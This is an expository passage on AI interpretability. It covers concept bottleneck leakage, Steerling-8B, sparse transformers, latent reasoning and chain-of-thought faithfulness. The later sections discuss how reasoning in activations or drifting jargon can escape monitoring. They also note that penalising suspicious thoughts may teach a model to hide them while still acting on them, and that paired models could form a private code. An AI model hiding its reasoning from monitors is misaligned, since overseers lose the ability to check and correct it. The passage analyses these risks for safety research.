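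Koh and colleagues trained the two parts either separately or together. Joint training makes this sum as small as possible:

error on the species + λ × (total error on the concepts)

A small λ lets the network distort the concepts to identify more species correctly. An ordinary network misidentified the species in 17.5 per cent of the photographs, compared with 19.9 per cent for a jointly trained bottleneck and 24 per cent for one with separately trained parts.

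A second task was to grade arthritis from knee X-rays. The jointly trained bottleneck, which used ten concepts such as bone spurs, did slightly better than an ordinary network. Radiologists use the same concepts to assign the grades, so the list probably left out little that mattered. Human concepts also helped when the researchers put the birds against unfamiliar backgrounds. The ordinary network misidentified 63 per cent of the birds and the joint bottleneck 48 per cent, presumably because the ordinary network had relied more on the scenery.

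How much a network loses therefore depends on how complete its list of concepts is. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that a bottleneck may discard useful information that the chosen concepts don't cover. A loan network restricted to income, debts and guarantors could not use direction 4,017, so it would lose whatever accuracy that direction had added.

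### Extra information in the concept scores

Some of the accuracy of bottleneck models comes from leakage, which means that the concept scores carry information beyond the concepts they are named after. Suppose any score above 0.5 for "red on the wing" counts as a yes. A network could give 0.91 to one red-winged species, 0.94 to a second and 0.97 to a third. A person would read all three scores as a yes, but the second part of the network could use the differences to tell the species apart.

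In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) estimated how well concepts alone identify a bird's species by training classifiers on the concepts that people had marked in each photograph. The best classifier was right 37.5 per cent of the time, whereas the reported accuracy of widely used bottleneck models is more than 70 per cent. Some of this difference may be legitimate, because only one online worker labelled each photograph, and a picture can show a precise shade where the label is just "red".

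Rounding every score to yes or no doesn't solve the problem, because researchers usually give every training photograph of a species the same concept labels, chosen by majority vote. A bird's legs get a label even when a branch hides them. A network can therefore do well by recognising the species first and then reporting the concepts that usually go with it. Its explanation would then be backwards, since it would have inferred the red wing from the species.

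Saralajew and colleagues found signs that this happens. When they restricted each concept score to a small patch of the picture, a simple classifier's accuracy at identifying the species from the scores fell from 72 to 43 per cent. Even then, the scores for wings and tails often depended on the bird's head. In another test, they blurred the body part a concept referred to. In one popular kind of bottleneck model, this lowered the concept's score by an average of only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, but changed the predicted species in 19 per cent of cases. If a score for "red on the wing" mostly tracks the species, a person who corrects it after looking at the wing may not get the effect they intended.

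Words leave less room for hidden information than decimal numbers do. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) replaces the scores with a written caption and keeps the part that writes it independent of the part that uses it, so training on the final answer can't change how captions are written. *Chat-CBM* (2025) also passes on concepts as words, and acknowledges that the system can represent less when its list of concepts is incomplete. A leaky bottleneck hides this limitation by letting through information that the concepts don't express, so readable concepts seem less limiting than they are.

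### A language model built around named concepts

Nobody could list by hand all the concepts a language model needs. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, used software to label more than a trillion word-pieces of text with about 33,000 concepts. They then trained Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, to divide its activation just before the output into three parts:

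activation = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

The model then computes a score for every possible word-piece by multiplying and adding, so each score is exactly the sum of what the concepts contribute. If Steerling wrote "refused", an auditor could see how much the concept "irregular income" had added to that word's score.

The model learns the unnamed concepts itself, to cover what the list leaves out. By the researchers' measure, the named and unnamed concepts together account for about 89 per cent of the finished model's scores. This figure doesn't separate the two kinds, so it doesn't show how much of the output people can understand.

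Leakage is possible here too. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also carries information about gender. Changing it would have exactly the effect the sum predicts, but the label would leave out part of the reason for that effect. They also don't claim that the whole model is understandable. The layers below the concepts are an ordinary network, so the sum could show that "irregular income" mattered without showing how the model arrived at that concept.

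The researchers compared Steerling with open models of similar size. Its average scores were lower than most of the others', especially after further training to follow instructions.

| Model | Before instruction training (seven tests) | After instruction training (six tests) |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
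| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Steerling scores about 10 per cent below the average of the other five in the first column and 26 per cent below it in the second. But the other five used between 2 and 16 times as much training computation, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the concepts.

A better test is to train the same model with and without the concept stage. Madsen and colleagues did this with smaller models and concluded that the concept stage reduces performance only slightly, and that the loss doesn't grow with scale. The result is encouraging, but the smallest models distort the comparison, because the concept stage makes up about 89 per cent of a model with 10 million weights, compared with 4 per cent of Steerling. Any estimate for models much larger than Steerling is still an extrapolation.

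### Networks with very few connections

Another approach is to make a network simple enough to follow without choosing its concepts in advance. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code and forced nearly all their weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes the network less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

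In Python, a piece of text must close with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. The researchers traced how one model chooses the matching mark and found a mechanism with nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later layer uses the first neuron to locate the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value from there. This value determines which mark the model uses to close the text.

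They also worked out how a model determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far and uses two brackets if the average is above a threshold. For example, if the threshold is 0.3, then after four word-pieces a list with one opening bracket gives 1/4 = 0.25 and a list inside another list gives 2/4 = 0.5, so the model closes both correctly. After 20 word-pieces, the list inside a list gives only 2/20 = 0.1, so the model would be expected to wrongly close it with one bracket.

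The real model failed on long lists, as the researchers had predicted. Ordinary networks of similar ability made the same mistake. The researchers' correct prediction about cases they hadn't yet tried is strong evidence that they understood the mechanism.

For tasks like these, the part of the network that performed the task was about 16 times smaller in sparse models than in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the leading models, and accept that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

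Later work has done more to improve the explanations than to reduce the drawbacks. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that people can make sense of many of the nonzero weights one at a time, which is not true of ordinary networks. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026), it is still hard to keep these models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

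### Reasoning without writing it down

Most language models write a chain of thought before they answer, which already makes their reasoning partly readable. After writing each word-piece, the model starts again at its first layer, and that piece is the only result from its last layer that it carries back.

Choosing one of 50,000 word-pieces can convey at most log₂(50,000) ≈ 15.6 bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. An activation in the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, contains 768 numbers. At 16 bits each, they take up 12,288 bits, nearly 790 times as much.

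This comparison overstates how much a model loses by writing. Many of those bits are in the last digits of the numbers, which hardly affect what the model does next, and numbers that rise and fall together carry some of the same information. A model can also write many word-pieces, and a hundred of them can convey up to 1,560 bits. While it writes, it can use activations it computed for earlier words, so the text isn't its only record of earlier steps. *Reflections on Neuralese*, an essay on reasoning in activations, also predicts that the theoretical ratio won't hold in practice.

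In 2024, Shibo Hao and colleagues at Meta built Coconut, a version of GPT-2 that skips the writing. It uses its last-layer activation as the next input to its first layer:

next input = r(last-layer activation)

*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) describes models of this kind, in which r either leaves the numbers unchanged or adjusts them in a way the model has learned. Quanta Magazine's *To Make Language Models Work Better, Researchers Sidestep Language* reports how Coconut compared with a GPT-2 model that wrote out its reasoning.

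| Test | Written reasoning | Coconut | Coconut's reasoning steps, compared with written word-pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 98.8% | 98.8% | About a tenth |
| Choosing from a large set of options | 77.5% | 97% | About a third |
| Elementary maths | 43% | 34% | About a third |

Hao thinks Coconut has an advantage on some problems because an activation can keep several possibilities open, while a sentence usually commits the model to one. But Coconut's saving was a factor of three to ten, far below 790, and it did worse at maths.

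By 2026, latent reasoning had improved, at least on short problems. In *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (Fan, Svete and Lee, 2026), latent reasoning in a model of 3 billion weights came within one percentage point of written reasoning on school maths and was 2.5 to 6.9 times faster. *Latent Thought Flow* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a method that did better than written reasoning in the paper's tests.

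Longer reasoning is harder to compress. In *Training Continuous Chain of Thought Models*, Yerram, He and Choi (2026) tested two latent methods on harder maths problems, for which a model's written reasoning averaged about 350 word-pieces. The latent methods solved only about 35 per cent as many problems as written reasoning did. Yerram and colleagues conclude that the usual tests, with reasoning of fewer than 100 word-pieces, make latent methods look more useful than they are.

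Latent reasoning can sometimes be read. Fan and colleagues trained a model so that each activation predicted a particular word-piece of a written solution, and they could then decode most of the solution's steps from the activations. Sometimes they also found valid steps from a different solution that the model had never seen for that problem. But the model answers from the activations and never uses the decoded words, so the activations may contain information that the words leave out, as leaky concept scores do. The researchers could test for this by replacing each activation with the numbers that represent its decoded word. A sharp drop in accuracy would mean the words left out something the model needed.

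A related method lets a model use some of its layers repeatedly before it writes anything. Tom Goldstein and colleagues built a model with eight layers that can repeat the middle four. If it runs those four 25 times, an input passes through 2 + 25 × 4 + 2 = 104 layers. The model learned to use more repetitions on harder problems.

*What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) describes a September 2026 report in The Information that OpenAI had built its Astra model with a new architecture that could make its reasoning harder to monitor. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said that if this was true, it might be the worst development for AI safety so far. Mint's opinion piece *Caution* identifies the reported method as recurrent depth, which means repeating layers as Goldstein's model does. It adds that OpenAI said it was less able to monitor Astra than the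 previous model.

OpenAI has also studied how its models changed between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. The Russian business site Инк reports that the newer models can increasingly solve hard problems without writing out the steps, which it attributes to their greater ability, their architecture and training, and efforts to save computation. Earlier OpenAI research found that a fairly small model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a stronger model with a short one. The small model is easier to monitor but uses more computation, which is one drawback of readable reasoning.

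### Whether written reasoning keeps its ordinary meaning

A chain of thought can become hard to read even if the model writes everything down. Developers often reward models for correct answers, which a model can reach while using words in unusual ways. Experiments with programs that invent their own languages show that the need to cooperate does little to make those languages resemble human languages.

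In 2017, Satwik Kottur and colleagues had two programs play a guessing game about objects that differed in colour, shape and style. Each property had four possible values, which made 64 objects. Only one program could see the object, and the other had to find out two of its properties by asking. When the programs had plenty of symbols, they could succeed by giving each object its own symbol, with no separate symbol for "red" or "square". Such a code doesn't work for new objects. The programs developed symbols for separate properties only after the researchers cut the vocabulary and stopped the answering program from remembering what came earlier in the conversation.

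Human speakers face similar limits, since they have imperfect memories and constantly need to describe new things. They also prefer short words for common things. Rahma Chaabouni and colleagues found in 2019 that programs developing their own messages used the longest ones for the most common items until the researchers penalised length. Programs that start without a human language seem to develop human-like features only when something in the task rewards those features.

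In 2017, Jacob Andreas and colleagues tried to translate such messages by looking at the situations in which programs send them. *Reflections on Neuralese* describes an experiment in which one program tells another which of two pictured birds has a star. A translator can learn what a message means by learning to predict from it which bird has the star. The essay points out that this method could miss deception. A model that plans to write secure code and a model that plans to sabotage it may both have received the request "Please write me secure code", so a translator that recovers only the request would translate both plans the same way.

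Language models learn from human writing, so they start with our vocabulary, but there are signs that some drift away from it. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* mentions chains of thought that mix English with Chinese or contain the model's own jargon. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research found words such as "marinade" and "watchers" far more often than normal in models' reasoning. The models often used them in several senses, and the researchers had trouble interpreting the words.

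A model's written reasoning may be readable but still unfaithful to the process that produced its answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites evidence that models often settle on an answer early in the reasoning and that what they write afterwards contributes little to that answer. The paper also distinguishes reasoning that is faithful from reasoning that is useful for monitoring. For example, if a model mentions a plan to cheat, a monitor can detect it even if the rest of the model's account is wrong.

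Developers could reward models for writing clearly, but the clear text might not be faithful. If they also penalised suspicious thoughts, a model might learn to leave those thoughts out and act on them anyway. *Reflections on Neuralese* therefore advises against strong training pressure on the chain of thought. But Kottur's result suggests that without any pressure, a model's words may lose their ordinary meanings. It may be safer to reward a model when a second model, given only the first model's reasoning, reaches the same answer. This would favour text that others can use, though two models trained together could still develop a private code.

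The public evidence doesn't show how quickly faithfulness is changing. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) finds that no leading developer publishes a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI report some results but use different measures. The paper recommends running the same tests before and after the later stages of training, since a drop in scores would show that those stages had made the reasoning less faithful.

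### Training a model on what it would say

Anthropic researchers have tried to change a model's unwritten reasoning by training what it says about that reasoning. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes the method, called counterfactual reflection training. The researchers interrupted a model during a task, asked it to reflect, and trained it to respond with ethical principles that applied to the situation. They did not directly train it to behave differently in the task.

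The model nevertheless behaved better when nobody interrupted it. Words such as "ethical", "honest" and "integrity" appeared in its J-space, the part of its activations that the Jacobian lens can express in words. When the researchers removed these concepts, most of the improvement disappeared. So the training had changed what the model did, largely through these concepts, as well as what it said about ethics.

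This is good evidence that developers can get a model to use chosen human concepts without building a bottleneck, but the model can still use everything else in its activations. A bank could train its model to write, if interrupted, that it should judge applicants by income and debts. The model might then rely more on both, but direction 4,017 could still determine some of its decisions.

The method could also make monitoring harder. If developers train a model until "honest" appears in its activations, an auditor learns less from later finding the word there. The auditor would have to remove the concept and see whether the model's behavior changed, as the Anthropic team did.

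### Readable parts and the working whole

A more ambitious proposal is to train an AI system to build its whole model of the world from symbols that work like human concepts. The system would store concepts such as "cat", "debt" and "pressure" separately, and could retrieve each one and combine it with others. This resembles the programs in Tenenbaum's account of human thought. Supporters argue that such symbols can hold an enormous amount of knowledge, because everything people consciously know, including all of science and technology, is in roughly this form. If people understood a superhuman world model as well as they understand their own, they could learn a great deal from it.

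The main objection is that people don't understand their own thinking very well. Scientists had to pass their knowledge on to one another, so it consists of steps people can communicate. But the thinking that produces a new idea often happens in one person's head, and good researchers can seldom say how they recognise a promising problem. A system restricted to steps it could explain might lose this judgement, and would then have trouble competing with ordinary neural networks.

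Even if it kept that judgement, people could understand every part and still not know why the whole works. Suppose the bank replaces its network with 5,000 rules in plain English, each of which slightly raises or lowers an applicant's score. One applicant needs a score of at least 0 and gets −3. No rule changed her score by more than 0.02, and 2,900 rules lowered it while 2,100 raised it. She could check any rule and still have no short answer to why the bank refused her. The bank also couldn't easily explain why these 5,000 rules predict repayment better than some other 5,000.

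Supporters can reply that people could group the rules. If 400 of them concern income that varies from month to month, "irregular income" might summarise their combined effect. This works only if the rules fall into groups that people can recognise, and making each rule readable doesn't guarantee that.

Readable rules would still make some checks much easier. The applicant could find and correct a false statement about her debts, and an auditor could confirm that no rule mentions ethnicity. But rules about postcode, surname and place of birth could together reveal ethnicity, so the auditor would also have to test the rules in combination.
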